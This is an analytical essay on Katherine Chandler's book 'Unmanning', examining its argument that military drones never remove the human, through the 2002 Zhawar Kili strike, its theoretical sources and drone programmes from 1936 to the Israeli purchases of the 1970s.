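# Katherine Chandler's "Unmanning": the argument that drones never remove the human, its evidence and its reception

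## The book and the drone strike it begins with

Katherine Chandler's *Unmanning: How Humans, Machines and Media Perform Drone Warfare* is a 190-page history of pilotless military aircraft between 1936 and 1992. Rutgers University Press published it in March 2020 in its War Culture series. Most of the aircraft are American, and the people who paid for the projects considered most of them failures. Chandler argues that "unmanned" aircraft have always depended on people, including engineers, operators, analysts and commanders. In her account, calling the aircraft unmanned lets a government deny these people's part in the violence while still depending on it, a denial she calls disavowal.

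Chandler earned a PhD in rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, with an additional specialism in new media. Georgetown University's profile page, *Kate Chandler*, lists her as an associate professor in its Culture and Politics Program. She came to the subject of drones largely by chance. In the acknowledgements to her dissertation, *Drone Flight and Failure* (2014), she recalls that after a guest lecture at the Berkeley Art Museum in 2009, the artist Paul Chan asked whether anyone would help film an intervention about drone warfare outside Las Vegas. She and a friend, Claudia Salamanca, volunteered, and the trip changed what she planned to do in graduate school.

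Chandler later told more of the story in a podcast interview, which Beryl Pong summarises in her review of the book for *Society and Space*. Chandler had been visiting places where violence had marked the landscape, including the minefields of Bosnia, and in 2009 she went to the Nevada nuclear test site. There she learned that crews were flying drones for the war on terror from Creech Air Force Base, which she describes as a converted corner of the test site. Because so little about the current drone programme was public, researching it was hardly practical, and she went to the archives instead.

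The dissertation runs from 1936 to 1973 and has two halves, one on drones as targets and weapons up to 1944, the other on drones as spy planes in the Cold War. The book keeps that outline and continues to 1992, adding a chapter on aircraft that the dissertation discussed only in its last pages. Its first chapter, "DRONE", covers the US Navy's radio-controlled target planes of the 1930s. "American Kamikaze" is about the television-guided assault drones of the Second World War, and "Unmanning" is about the Firebee, a jet-powered target, and the push for pilotless spying after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 in 1960. "Buffalo Hunter" runs from the nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll in 1946 to reconnaissance over Vietnam. "Pioneer", the new chapter, covers the aircraft Israel flew over Lebanon in the 1980s and what the United States took from them. The conclusion, "Nobody's Perfect", is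 named after a comic film that the Firebee's manufacturer made about its own crashes.

All of this is history, but Chandler opens with an event from 2002, after her period ends.

### The word and the aircraft

In 1936 Delmar Fahrney, the officer in charge of the project, and a colleague at the Naval Research Laboratory coined "drone" as a Navy code name for a plane that gunners on the ground could practise shooting at. The American military still uses the word in that sense, and Chandler notes that crews of the armed Predator have worn patches with the message that they are not drones because "We shoot back". Almost everyone else now uses it for any pilotless aircraft. Chandler uses it more broadly still, counting the operators, cameras and radio links as parts of the drone.

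The drone in Chandler's opening example is the Predator, a slow, light aircraft made by the Californian company General Atomics. It is 27 feet long, with a wingspan of almost 49 feet and a propeller at the tail. According to CBS News' *Unmanned Bombers Over Afghanistan*, it carried two colour video cameras and sent back pictures by satellite in near real time. It could stay in the air for a day or more. During the 1990s American forces flew it unarmed over the Balkans.

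The usual account of how the Predator came to carry missiles starts with Osama bin Laden. *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (Woods, 2015) describes how a Predator first crossed into Afghanistan on 7 September 2000 and, on the 25th, sent back live pictures of a tall man in white robes, surrounded by a security detail, at Tarnak Farms near Kandahar. A senior Pentagon official told Woods that the CIA's drones had bin Laden in view for a total of four hours and 23 minutes over several missions. The only weapon available was a cruise missile fired from a submarine in the Gulf. By the time officials had issued orders, checked coordinates and consulted lawyers, and the missile had arrived, the man might have left. When the Air Force's leaders watched the video, someone proposed putting a Hellfire, a light laser-guided anti-tank missile, on the Predator itself.

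The Air Force had already chosen a missile for the Predator and found the money to fit it before anyone filmed the man in white. Air & Space Magazine's *Hellfire Meets Predator* traces the project to General John Jumper, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, who announced it on 1 May 2000, four months before the first flight over Afghanistan and for reasons unrelated to bin Laden. Jumper had already had the Air Force try laser designators on the aircraft, and he thought a weapon was "the next logical step". His engineers chose the Hellfire because it weighed only 98 pounds and the Army had more than 11,000 of them in store. By mid-July Jumper had promised $3 million for the work. The footage gave the project an urgent use, and after 11 September 2001 the CIA shipped the armed version to the war while engineers were still testing it.

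In testimony to Congress in February 2002, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld explained the appeal of arming the Predator. If a Predator that only gathers intelligence is replaced with one that can also fire, he said, "you've got different lethality". The budget he was defending included more than a billion dollars for unmanned aircraft. It had gone to Congress on 4 February, the day of the drone strike that opens Chandler's book.

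### Zhawar Kili, 4 February 2002

Zhawar Kili is a complex of caves and camps in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, close to the Pakistani border. The CIA helped pay for it in the 1980s, when Afghan fighters were using it against the Soviet army. The United States fired cruise missiles at it in 1998, bombed it heavily from late 2001 and sent in demolition teams in January 2002. On 4 February, the operators of a CIA-run Predator drone watching the area saw a group of men who seemed to treat a tall man among them with respect. The operators fired a single Hellfire missile, killing three men.

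While bad weather kept American troops away from the site for days, television news reported between 6 and 8 February that bin Laden might be dead. In a report carried by the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, an unnamed American official said only that the dead man was "clearly someone who was senior". A Reuters dispatch in Dawn mentioned the talk of a tall al Qaeda leader and also cited a private Afghan news agency, which had already obtained the names of the dead from tribal elders: Munir Ahmad, Jehangir Khan and Daraz Khan.

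On 11 February the *Washington Post* ran a story from the area in which villagers described the three as peasants gathering scrap metal. American soldiers had stopped its reporter short of the site. PBS NewsHour's *Military Mistakes in Afghanistan* relayed the warning that the reporter attributed to their commander: "If you go further, you will be shot." Ten years later the human rights researcher John Sifton, in The Nation's *A Brief History of Drones* (2012), drew together what journalists had learned from the families. Daraz Khan was about 31 and came from the village of Lalazha. Jehangir Khan, about 28, and Mir Ahmed, about 30, came from Patalan. They had climbed up to look for shrapnel and bomb fins, which sold for about 50 cents a camel load. Sifton identifies Daraz Khan as the tall man; he stood five feet eleven, some six inches shorter than bin Laden. (The summary of the *Post* story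 in Dawn's *US missile killed peasant, says report* (2002) gives that part to Mir Ahmed, so even this detail is unsettled.)

The Pentagon answered the same day. Rear Admiral John Stufflebeem told reporters that troops had searched the site and a nearby village and had talked to local people (CNN, *Clark, Stufflebeem Hold Pentagon Briefing*, 2002). This put officials "in a comfort zone", he said, "that these were not innocents". The Pentagon spokeswoman, Victoria Clarke, was convinced that it had been "an appropriate target", but added that "we do not know yet exactly who it was".

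Three days later The Washington Times (2002) printed the fullest version of the official case. A senior military officer believed that the missile had killed an al Qaeda finance director, whom he would not name. Officials who had followed the video said that the men were holding a meeting and had picked nothing up from the ground. The search had found small arms, grenade launchers, airline schedules and credit card applications. Officials suggested that the villagers knew the United States paid compensation for mistaken killings.

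Weapons and ammunition are to be expected at an old training camp, and some press reports at the time suggested that the dead were scavenging for such leftovers. The papers are odder, but foreign fighters had lived there. Chandler points out that no official ever confirmed the story of the finance director. The villagers' account of who the men were is much stronger, since it includes three names, two villages, and families and graves that reporters saw. It is harder to establish what the men were doing on the hillside, though they may have been collecting scrap.

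### Was it the first?

Armed Predators had been at war for four months by then. CBS News had reported them on combat missions over Afghanistan in October 2001. Woods dates the first shot to 7 October, the opening night of the war, when a CIA-controlled Predator followed a convoy believed to be carrying the Taliban leader, Mullah Omar. The missile hit a vehicle outside the building Omar had entered and killed several bodyguards, but Omar escaped. By mid-November, the CIA's drones had reportedly fired about 40 Hellfire missiles.

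The February strike at Zhawar Kili may still have been the CIA's first use of a drone for a targeted killing, which is a state's deliberate killing of a chosen person who is not in its custody. Sifton describes it that way, and says that the earlier shots supported a military campaign while this one was separate from any military operation. The line between the two kinds of strike is thin, though, because the shot of 7 October was fired during a hunt for one particular man. The Zhawar Kili strike is also an unusual targeted killing, because the people who chose the target did not know who he was.

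The case interests Chandler because officials were still explaining themselves, and her use of it does not depend on whether it was the first of any kind. By 2014, she wrote in the dissertation, officials did not respond at all to questions about CIA drone strikes, whereas in February 2002 reporters at the Pentagon could ask who had pulled the trigger and on what grounds.

### Who chose the targets

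Official accounts of the military's role changed from day to day. On 11 February Stufflebeem told the briefing that Central Command, the military headquarters running the war, had not been "actively participating" in the strike, which was a CIA mission. The next day General Richard Myers, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that there had been close coordination, "like there always is". By 14 February officials were telling The Washington Times that the CIA and Central Command had watched the men together and had both agreed that they were al Qaeda. Calling it "a CIA strike" also doesn't establish who operated the drone, since the military was lending the agency serving personnel to operate its drones. Responsibility for the first strike, in October, was unclear too. Dave Deptula, one of the two Air Force generals coordinating the air war that night, told Woods more than a decade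 later that it was still not certain who had given the order to fire.

Rumsfeld spoke about the strike on 12 February, in a session recorded in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2002). He said the people responsible for such judgments had made them based on the men's behaviour, their equipment and information built up over weeks. He called those people honourable and skilled. Asked whether the target had been legitimate, he said that was not for him to say and added, "I was not in the control booth". He said of the shot, "A decision was made to fire the Hellfire missile. It was fired." Sifton calls this the passive voice of government.

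Rumsfeld talked about people throughout and never blamed a machine. But he did not give their names or ranks, and they worked for an agency that held no press briefings, so nobody could question them.

The identification relied mostly on video. An official told The Washington Times that it showed the man in Arab dress fairly close up but was "not good enough to detect facial stuff". The identification therefore depended on behavior, because one man was treated with deference and others seemed to be arranging security. Stufflebeem said the military's own practice was similar. Commanders looked for certain indicators, which he called "trip wires", and could strike once a target had met them. When reporters later asked for proof, officials cited the hours of surveillance and what soldiers had found on the ground. Chandler focuses on the surveillance, in which the camera that had guided the missile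 also supplied the evidence that the missile had hit the right men.

In her view, the definition of the enemy, the evidence that someone fit it and the authority to act on that evidence had all become part of one system of people and equipment. That makes it hard to say which person, or what in the arrangement that joined them, decided that Daraz Khan, Jehangir Khan and Mir Ahmed were targets. An operator or analyst interpreted a gesture on a screen as reverence. Someone had already ruled that such signs were enough to justify killing, and someone at the CIA, Central Command or both agreed that these three men showed them.

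## The argument and the theories behind it

People chose the three men at Zhawar Kili as targets, but nobody outside the government could later find out who had chosen them. Chandler calls the process that leads to this "unmanning". She describes it, in a line from the book that Beryl Pong quotes in Society and Space, as "a contingent set of situated practices imperfectly made by human, media, and machine". In other words, people have to keep working to make a system full of people look as if it ran without them, and they often fail.

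Chandler's argument begins with what a drone consists of. *A Drone Manifesto*, an article she published before the book, suggests thinking of it more as an information system than as an aircraft. Satellite links, video and radio connect the plane to sensor operators, image analysts, lawyers and troops on the ground, but officials and journalists speak of the whole arrangement as a single machine. Her example is a 2015 Wall Street Journal headline, "Hacker Killed by Drone Was Islamic State's 'Secret Weapon'". The headline describes the drone as the killer and the dead man, Junaid Hussain, as a weapon. It leaves out the operators and the intelligence staff, probably American and British, who worked on the strike.

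Describing a drone as simply responding to an enemy makes "enemy" seem like something its instruments detect, when in fact somebody had to decide what would count as one. Treating the drone as an invention of the war on terror helps hide that decision, because it leaves out more than sixty years of earlier projects in which the people are easier to see. Looking to the future can also hide it. Hall (2021), in *Book review*, published in Security Dialogue, cites Nikola Tesla's 1921 warning about coming armies and navies "with not a man onboard". At the time, piloted aircraft were already bombing people in colonial "small wars".

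Failure brings the people back into view. When a plane crashes, a radio link drops or a missile kills the wrong man, somebody has to explain what happened, and the explanation includes operators, contractors and commanders. After villagers said that the dead at Zhawar Kili were peasants, officials had to defend the strike, which they did by vouching for the people responsible.

Chandler's word "disavowal" is more exact than "concealment" because someone who disavows a thing still relies on it. Officials defending the February 2002 strike relied on the hours people had spent watching as proof of care, but would not say who had been watching. Chandler finds something similar in official documents, which present drones both as technologies that exceed human limits and as mere tools, and in either case leave nobody's political judgment open to discussion. Shiloh Krupar, introducing Antipode's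 *Book Review Symposium* in 2022, concludes that this denial produces the remoteness and machine-like control that people usually take for features of the technology.

Unmanning differs from the idea that agency is spread across people and machines, because one can accept that a strike is the joint work of many people and devices without denying anyone's part in it. Unmanning hides the people on the ground as well as the operators. In a passage that Hall quotes, Chandler writes that American global control "is only made conceptually possible by erasing the land below", and she means the inhabitants too.

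### Three claims of different strength

Chandler makes a descriptive claim, a political claim and a causal claim, which need to be assessed separately because the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

The descriptive claim is that people remain in every drone system. *From a View to a Kill* (Gregory, 2011) reports that the US Air Force needed 185 people to keep one Predator or its larger successor, the Reaper, on patrol around the clock. Of these, 59 were in Afghanistan to launch and recover the aircraft, 43 were at Creech, and 83 processed what the sensors collected. Lawyers and commanders at the air operations centre in Qatar were additional. The claim is secure, and hardly anyone contests it. The Air Force itself prefers the term "remotely piloted aircraft".

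That preference is a problem for the political claim, which is that the word "unmanned" hides the people. Proving it would take evidence that audiences who hear the word hold people less responsible, or that officials use it when they would otherwise have to name someone. Chandler works by close reading of press releases, briefings, reports and films, which can show that a text leaves out the operator but not what readers concluded from it. And at Zhawar Kili it was the CIA's secrecy that shielded the people involved, and it would have shielded the crew of a piloted aircraft just as well. Chandler can answer that unmanning is a set of practices and doesn't depend on one adjective, but the more practices it covers, the harder it is to distinguish from ordinary official secrecy.

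Chandler's causal claim is that hiding the human role helps make targeted killing possible. In a sentence Hall quotes from the book's introduction, Chandler writes that unmanning sets up a disavowal "to establish conditions for contemporary targeted killing". "Conditions" could mean only that the idea of a machine-like strike made such killing easier to imagine and defend. A stronger reading is that there would have been fewer strikes, or different ones, if the human role had been visible. Supporting that reading would require a comparison, or documents in which officials choose a drone because nobody will have to answer for what it does.

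A rough comparison using Gregory's figures doesn't favour the strong reading, because drone operations grew fast whether or not the public could see the operators. Western journalists wrote a great deal about the Air Force crews in Nevada, yet the Air Force went from flying six Predator and Reaper patrols a day in 2004 to 53 by 2010. The CIA's chain of command for Pakistan stayed mostly hidden, and the agency carried out 46 strikes there up to the end of 2008 and another 170 in the next two years.

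An empty cockpit also makes a mission less politically risky because no American pilot can die or be captured, and this would be true even if the operators spoke publicly about their work. The causal claim is therefore hard to support. It requires separating the effect of having no one on board from the effect of talking as if no one were involved, and the two occur together nearly everywhere in the history of these programmes.

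### Borrowed tools

Chandler takes the idea that humans and machines form one thing largely from Donna Haraway, a historian of science whose essay "A Cyborg Manifesto" appeared in 1985. A cyborg is a fusion of organism and machine. Haraway knew that the cyborg came out of Cold War military research, but she hoped feminists could use it to challenge rigid divisions between human and machine, man and woman, and public and private. Chandler argues that today's drone might be such a cyborg, though its makers never acknowledge the mixture. She departs from the essay's hopeful side by arguing that the military has achieved the fusion and kept all the divisions. She notes that even the word "unmanned" plays on the opposition of men and women.

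Chandler takes the principle that every view is from somewhere from Haraway's later essay on "situated knowledges". Haraway called the pretence of seeing everything from nowhere "the god trick". Pong connects this with the book's interest in failure. A frozen or blurred picture reminds the viewer that it came from a particular camera over a particular link, and that somebody had to make sense of it.

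Bruno Latour, the French sociologist of science, argues that people never act purely as people or things purely as things. In his best-known example, a person holding a gun is a different actor from the same person unarmed, so neither "guns kill" nor "people kill" is adequate. Chandler accepts this and asks why, if humans and technologies are so mixed, everyone involved with drones keeps separating them. She brings in law and politics through Sheila Jasanoff's concept of co-production, the making of knowledge and technology together with social order. In her dissertation she uses it against *Living Under Drones*, a report by the New York University and Stanford law schools that judged American strikes by international law. She thinks the report raises important questions but overlooks how far drones are already changing the legal categories it applies to them. Gregory records an example,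 though he doesn't use the term. A military lawyer at the Qatar centre said that drone surveillance let his colleagues apply the laws of war "with almost mathematical precision", where before they had only had concepts. If military lawyers reason this way, they have begun to judge the use of drone cameras by a standard that comes from the cameras themselves.

Charis Thompson, who co-chaired Chandler's dissertation committee, coined the term "ontological choreography" in her study of fertility clinics. It describes how people there fit together quite different kinds of things, such as embryos, contracts, money and kinship, to produce a parent with a child. Chandler borrows the idea and adds the reverse process. Engineers and officers work hard to fit operator, aircraft and camera together, and then they or their spokesmen separate the parts and deny the connection. This borrowing brings Chandler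 closer to her own thesis than any of her others.

*A Drone Manifesto* shows how this separation can work in practice. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who wrote a history of missile guidance, used "black box" for any device that its users think simply does its job, so that they don't need to know how it works inside. Chandler adds the term's meaning in cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and communication, whose founders described both animals and machines by their inputs and outputs. In that description, a human controller's command is just another input. She finds this effect in 1953 publicity for the Firebee target drone, which reduces the operator to "ghostlike controls".

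Chandler takes her historical method from Michel Foucault. A genealogy, in his sense, traces the accidents, breaks and odd mixtures that later accounts smooth over, rather than a thing's growth from its origin. Earlier historians of pilotless aircraft had told a story of growth, and one of them, Lawrence Newcome, drew it as a tree, with radio-controlled planes at the root and target drones, cruise missiles and modern drones as branches. Chandler instead studies the untidy record, in which the same word names a target and a weapon. She writes that there are only disjointed histories "that we connect, partially, in hindsight". If so, the early programmes can show that today's drones were not inevitable, but they can't easily support her causal claim that one programme's disavowals led to the next one's killings.

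Chandler uses media studies to explain how the parts join. She starts from Marshall McLuhan's argument that a medium matters for the new scale it gives to human affairs, whatever it carries. She also draws on Lisa Parks's work on satellite television, which gives viewers a sense of "simultaneous connection and separation". Drone video creates an unusually strong sense of both, because an operator thousands of miles away can see two men closely enough to read deference in one man's gesture.

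The verb "perform" in the subtitle has two senses. Philosophers call an utterance performative when saying it does something, as when a registrar pronounces a couple married. For Chandler, calling an aircraft unmanned helps create the separation the word seems only to describe. The other sense is theatrical. She quotes an Afghan commander who called the February 2002 strike "theater", and on that view the strike was partly a show for people far from the hillside.

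### Opponents of drones make the same cut

In *A Drone Manifesto*, Chandler uses the argument against critics of drone warfare. George Brant's play *Grounded* (2013) follows a fighter pilot who becomes pregnant and is reassigned to flying a Reaper from Nevada. After months of watching grey video, she breaks down and refuses to fire when she mistakes a child on the screen for her own daughter. Chandler notes that the pilot had earlier bombed "minarets and concrete" from her jet without remorse. The play makes the drone the problem, although the ease of the earlier bombing should be just as chilling. It also puts the whole burden on one woman and shows almost nothing of the military hierarchy or the country she is watching.

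In December 2013 an American missile strike on a wedding procession in Yemen killed twelve people. The antiwar group CODEPINK responded in May 2014 by staging a wedding in front of the White House, with a simulated strike and bloodstained sheets. Chandler supports holding the United States responsible for such deaths, but she objects that white American actors took the place of the Yemenis and that the performance left out Yemen's internal conflicts and the Yemeni government's reported part in supplying intelligence. She is right about what was omitted, but her criticism is less fair to a protest whose stated purpose was to make Americans imagine the fear. It would have been hard to do that with a street performance about intelligence sharing.

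Chandler ends with the sentence "I am not not a drone". She means the double negative as an acceptance of responsibility, because citizens of a country that fights with drones can't place themselves wholly outside the system. But a citizen surely doesn't bear the same responsibility for a strike as the pilot or the official who wrote the targeting rules, and the slogan doesn't distinguish between them.

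### Seeing and killing

Two other theorists had explained drone warfare mainly through vision. The geographer Derek Gregory argues that drone crews see through what he calls a scopic regime, a way of seeing that a culture constructs and its members share. Pong cites *A Theory of the Drone*, by the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou, as an example of accounts that treat the drone as a "god's eye" with near-total surveillance. Chandler objects that both theorists make the system seem too seamless. In her view, the whole network of people, rules, machines and links, with all its faults, organises a strike, and the picture on the screen is one part of that network.

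Gregory argues that drone crews feel close to the battlefield, and that this is dangerous because the people they feel close to are American soldiers. He is answering the familiar complaint that drones turn war into a video game. Crews in Nevada told interviewers that they felt only "eighteen inches from the battlefield", the distance from eye to screen, and Gregory believes them. His main evidence is a transcript that the Los Angeles Times obtained of an operation in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, on 21 February 2010. A special forces team was moving in to search the village of Khod when a gunship crew spotted three vehicles five miles away. The Predator crew who took over watching them hoped that the objects they could see were rifles. When an image analyst reported at least one child, the pilot complained that the analyst was quick to report children and slow to report a rifle. The passengers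 got out to pray, and the crew took this as a sign that they were Taliban. By the time two helicopters attacked, the convoy was 12 miles from Khod and no longer heading for it. The attack killed at least 23 people, all of them civilians and most of them Hazaras, a people who have traditionally opposed the Taliban.

Gregory concludes that it was "virtually impossible" for the victims to appear as civilians until it was too late. Yet an analyst watching the same video had seen a child. The outcome depended on whose reading of the video counted and who could communicate with whom. The analysts could communicate only with the Predator crew, and the controller with the ground team had no laptop to watch the video on. These details all come from Gregory's own account, and they are the best support for Chandler's reply. They don't refute his explanation, however, because the pilot's readiness to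 dismiss the analyst still needs explaining, and loyalty to the soldiers on the ground explains it very well.

The word "unmanned" also fits this case poorly, because the human role was in plain view. Helicopter crews did the shooting, and an Army inquiry blamed the Predator crew for "unprofessional and inaccurate reporting". Gregory objects that blaming the Predator crew alone obscures the system that had immersed them in the fight, so officials can evidently hide a network by focusing on a person as well as by focusing on a machine.

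Gregory writes about more than the drone's view. He describes the "kill-chain", the military's term for the steps from finding a target to striking it, as "a dispersed and distributed apparatus" of people, objects and practices, and he remarks in a note that "unmanned" is misleading. In *Drone geographies*, he complains that critics are too preoccupied with the drone as an object, and Chandler cites that article for her own list of the people in the network. She adds a longer history and attention to denial.

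Chamayou's view is further from Chandler's, though not as far as the label "god's eye" suggests. Gregory (2016), in *The Territory of the Screen*, summarises Chamayou's thesis as a change in the nature of war, from combat on a battlefield to pursuit across a hunting ground. In *Surveillance and Annihilation*, a chapter of his book, Chamayou sets out the principles behind drone surveillance. Its promoters want to watch a whole town continuously and keep the recordings so that an analyst can trace anyone's past movements. They also want to combine the pictures with intercepted calls, build up each person's "pattern of life" and pick out abnormal behaviour. Such a system can "identify" people whose names nobody knows by matching them to a type. This account closely describes how the men at Zhawar Kili died, and Chandler's emphasis on the network does not replace it.

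Chamayou does not believe that drone surveillance works as promised, either. He reports that the existing wide-area cameras were too coarse to follow individuals and that American drones recorded 24 years' worth of video in 2009 alone, far more than anyone could use. He says he is describing the reasoning behind these systems "without regard to their present efficacy". He attributes the constant watch more to the reorganisation of work, with operators relieving one another in eight-hour shifts, than to the machine's capabilities. The terror that people in Waziristan described to researchers does not depend on good pictures, since people on the ground cannot know what the operators see.

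Chandler and Chamayou still disagree about what failure does. Chandler looks to errors to discredit the drone's claim to be all-seeing, which she calls "error-prone and ultimately undecipherable" in a sentence both Pong and Hall quote. Chamayou thinks such surveillance is dangerous precisely because its foundations are weak, since the people who rely on it act on guesses. The Uruzgan transcript supports Chamayou here, and it suggests that "undecipherable" is too strong. An analyst understood the picture well enough to report a child, and the pilot argued with him.

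## The five drone programmes the book uses as evidence

Chandler uses five episodes, one per chapter, to support her claim that failure brings people back into view. Much of her evidence comes from papers that drone enthusiasts collected. Delmar Fahrney, who ran the Navy's first drone project, gathered more than a hundred boxes of records, now in the National Archives, and wrote a 1,600-page history that he never managed to publish. William Wagner, the public relations manager at Ryan Aeronautical, which made the Firebee, built up the company's library. Chandler also used museum collections, declassified Air Force reports and, as Pong notes in Society and Space, Israeli military archives in Tel Aviv. Her open-access dissertation gives the most detail on the first three episodes and on Vietnam, but leaves out the Bikini tests.

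### Planes built to be shot at

In March 1936 the Chief of Naval Operations, William Standley, asked for radio-controlled target planes. He had just watched British gunners fire at one called the Queen Bee. American crews practised on sleeves that a piloted plane towed along a set course, which prepared them poorly for a bomber that could turn.

In the dissertation, Chandler describes how Fahrney's engineers fitted a training plane with radio gear and steered it from a second plane. On early flights a "safety pilot" sat in the drone, ready to take over. When the safety pilot, Fred Wallace, first switched on the radio control, the plane lurched about because someone had crossed the wires for left and right. The team took several minutes to realise this because Wallace kept switching the gear off and levelling the plane, which hid the fault.

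In November 1937 the team flew a drone with nobody inside. They called this "Nolo", a play on "solo" that later came to stand for "no live operator". Wallace now flew the plane by radio from the air, then handed it to an operator on the ground. It pitched forward on landing and lost its front wheel. Landing was awkward because the ground operator faced the incoming plane and had to imagine himself on board to avoid confusing left and right. Chandler infers from details like these that removing the pilot created new jobs for people elsewhere, and that the plane crashed when the connection between them and the machine broke down.

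Gunnery trials began in August 1938. Gunners on the carrier *Ranger* had done well against sleeve targets but missed the drone on both runs. Its operators then lost control and it fell into the sea. A few weeks later the crew of the *Utah* shot down a diving drone, and their commander decided that worries about the fleet's defences were mistaken. The following March, the *Utah*'s gunners fired about 1,500 rounds at diving drones without a hit. In 99 trials between 1938 and 1940, the drone unit lost 19 aircraft to breakdowns, weather or unknown causes, and gunners hit 17. A Navy board that reviewed the results in 1940 called confidence in the fleet's anti-aircraft defences a "dangerous misconception". At Pearl Harbor, Navy gunners shot down 29 of 353 attacking planes.

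This programme is hard to call a failure. The drones often crashed, but the Navy had built them to test its gunners, and the low number of hits was a result of that test. Target drones also became a large business. By 1945, a company founded by the Hollywood actor Reginald Denny had built more than 10,000 small radio-controlled ones.

### American kamikaze

In 1934, Vladimir Zworykin, a television pioneer at the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), sent the company's president a memorandum proposing "a flying torpedo with an electric eye". A camera in the weapon would send pictures to a plane some distance away, and the plane's crew would steer the weapon into its target. Zworykin wrote that, according to newspapers, the Japanese had organised a "Suicide Corps" to guide torpedoes. He thought Americans could hardly do the same, but that television could give "practically the same results as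 the suicide pilot". Eight days after Pearl Harbor, Navy captain Oscar Smith, who knew nothing of the secret work already under way, proposed a radio-controlled plane as "a suicide pilot who will not falter".

Chandler argues that both men used an American stereotype of the Japanese to promote a weapon, while its backers presented it as proof of American superiority. Smith's letter is the safer evidence, because Chandler quotes Zworykin's memorandum from a 1946 reprint, which came after the kamikaze attacks, and she suggests that Zworykin may have drawn on Smith's ideas for it.

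A Navy unit took the television drones to the South Pacific in 1944. Between 27 September and 26 October it launched 46 of them at Japanese positions. Of these, 29 detonated, though not necessarily on target, and the others were lost to mechanical faults, weather or anti-aircraft fire. The commanders put their hits at almost half and thought that a strong record, but in most attacks the operators could barely see the target on the screen or could not see it at all.

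In Europe, American crews used the same television equipment to steer worn-out B-17 bombers packed with explosives. The dissertation lists twelve such missions (thirteen in its chapter outline). One hit its intended target, a German oil refinery. On 3 September 1944 a crew aimed for Helgoland, an island in the North Sea. One crew member later described seeing streetcars on his screen and the enemy running for cover "by the hundred". The Army's summary reported that the picture was poor and that the bomber left a crater near some barracks on a neighbouring island, which the operator had mistaken for Helgoland.

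The chapter takes its title from a memoir by James Hall, who operated the Navy drones in the Pacific. On 15 October 1944 his drone veered off course, and he watched a red cross on a white roof grow larger until the screen went blank. The official diary listed a television failure as the cause and placed the crash at "the south end of Hospital Ridge", with no mention of a building. Hall never knew for certain that it was a hospital. His story is the chapter's best example of what Chandler means by disavowal, because the official entry included the technical fault but left out what Hall had seen. However, the example depends on one man's memoir, published forty years later.

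The Navy had decided to end the programme before the unit flew its first combat mission, so combat results can't explain the cancellation. Chandler is right to look to admirals and budgets for the reasons. After the month's trial, the unit's thirty control planes were dumped in a lagoon.

### The Firebee and the captured pilot

Operators easily stalled the Firebee because it flew too fast and too far for them to see, so Ryan's engineers preset the engine power and speed for particular rates of climb and dive. The company's publicists called the result an "electronic brain". But the aircraft still took only five kinds of radio command, and engineers had decided its automatic responses beforehand. In a 1981 report, two of those engineers wrote that the programme was like Topsy and "just grew". Topsy is the enslaved girl in *Uncle Tom's Cabin* who supposes that nobody made her. Chandler objects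 to the racial image and points out that the joke leaves the engineers out of their own work.

Chandler found that planning for spy drones began before 1 May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. That event is the usual starting point for explanations of pilotless spying. In 1959, two Air Force reconnaissance officers were discussing what to do if they lost a U-2, and a vice-president of the firm that made its cameras suggested drones. "What drone?" they asked. Ryan's Robert Schwanhausser briefed the Air Force on a reconnaissance version of the Firebee drone on 21 April 1960, ten days before Powers was captured. Even after the capture, the Secretary of Defense sent the proposal back with a note that he thought "we weren't going in this direction". The Air Force paid for four aircraft only in February 1962. Powers's capture gave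 a new argument to people who were already promoting the idea, much as the footage of bin Laden later did for the armed Predator.

Air Force staff made that argument in a 1961 position paper, which said that drones would make it easier to get presidential approval for spy flights because no pilot could be taken prisoner. The paper also listed "political, diplomatic and public acceptability" and "increased security and cover" among the advantages. This is the closest Chandler's evidence comes to supporting her causal claim, since officials wanted the aircraft partly because its flights would be easier to approve and to hide. But whatever the aircraft was called, its main attraction was still that it had no pilot on board.

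### Bikini and Vietnam

In 1946 the American Army and Navy flew radio-controlled planes to photograph two nuclear explosions at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. According to Pong, Chandler studies a scrapbook of the operation that puts pictures of the islanders' last days on the atoll in a separate section headed "Natives". Chandler argues that the scrapbook helped to erase the islanders even as it documented them, by treating the loss of their home as a side-story to an American scientific feat. Hall adds that the chapter follows the islanders' displacement and the lasting effects on their health.

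The argument about the scrapbook is persuasive, but more as a point about nuclear testing than about drones. The islanders would still have lost their home to the bombs if pilots had taken the photographs.

The second half of the chapter is about Vietnam, where the evidence bears directly on unmanning. According to the dissertation, modified Firebees flew more than 3,000 missions over Southeast Asia from 1964. A crew released each drone from a cargo plane, and it followed a programmed route, photographed its targets and came down by parachute. On the early missions, helicopters picked up the drones in Taiwan and a courier jet carried the film to Omaha, Nebraska. Route preparation began at about 3:30 a.m., with one man reading out the program while another entered it. An Air Force team and a Ryan team then checked each other's work. For the first year and a half, a Ryan employee, Dale Weaver,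 went on almost every mission because the Air Force kept rotating its own men home.

The drones strayed anyway. One flew two degrees off course and turned eight nautical miles short. In October 1968 another, with a faulty altitude control, flew over North Vietnam at about 150 feet instead of 1,500. It passed under a power line and brought back a photograph of people on a road staring up at it. Chandler uses the picture to show that the people below could look back. It also shows that the secrecy was not meant to keep the flights from the North Vietnamese. Major Paul Elder, who wrote the Air Force's confidential history of the flights in 1973, remarked that they were "undoubtedly familiar" with the little aircraft buzzing their cities.

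Elder wrote about Buffalo Hunter, the code name for low-level drone flights between 1970 and 1972. In more than 1,000 missions, the drones were sent after over 13,000 targets and photographed nearly 5,000, or about 40 per cent. Chandler stresses the 60 per cent they missed, while Elder stressed that the operation had "never lost a crew member". He also noted in his report that under heavy cloud only drones could fly low enough to take pictures. The dissertation doesn't give the rate for piloted planes sent after similar targets in similar weather, which one would need to judge whether 40 per cent was a failure.

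### The Pioneer and two kinds of corruption

Israel bought a spying version of the Firebee in 1971. The State Department approved the sale as a purchase of target drones, although Ryan's Washington representative had told officials the aircraft's real purpose. Wagner and a co-author later explained that the department regarded such drones as defensive because, "being unmanned", they were "considered nonpolitical". Here the absence of a pilot affected an official decision, much as Chandler's political claim would predict. But the explanation is second-hand, and the two men also cited the drones' lack of weapons.

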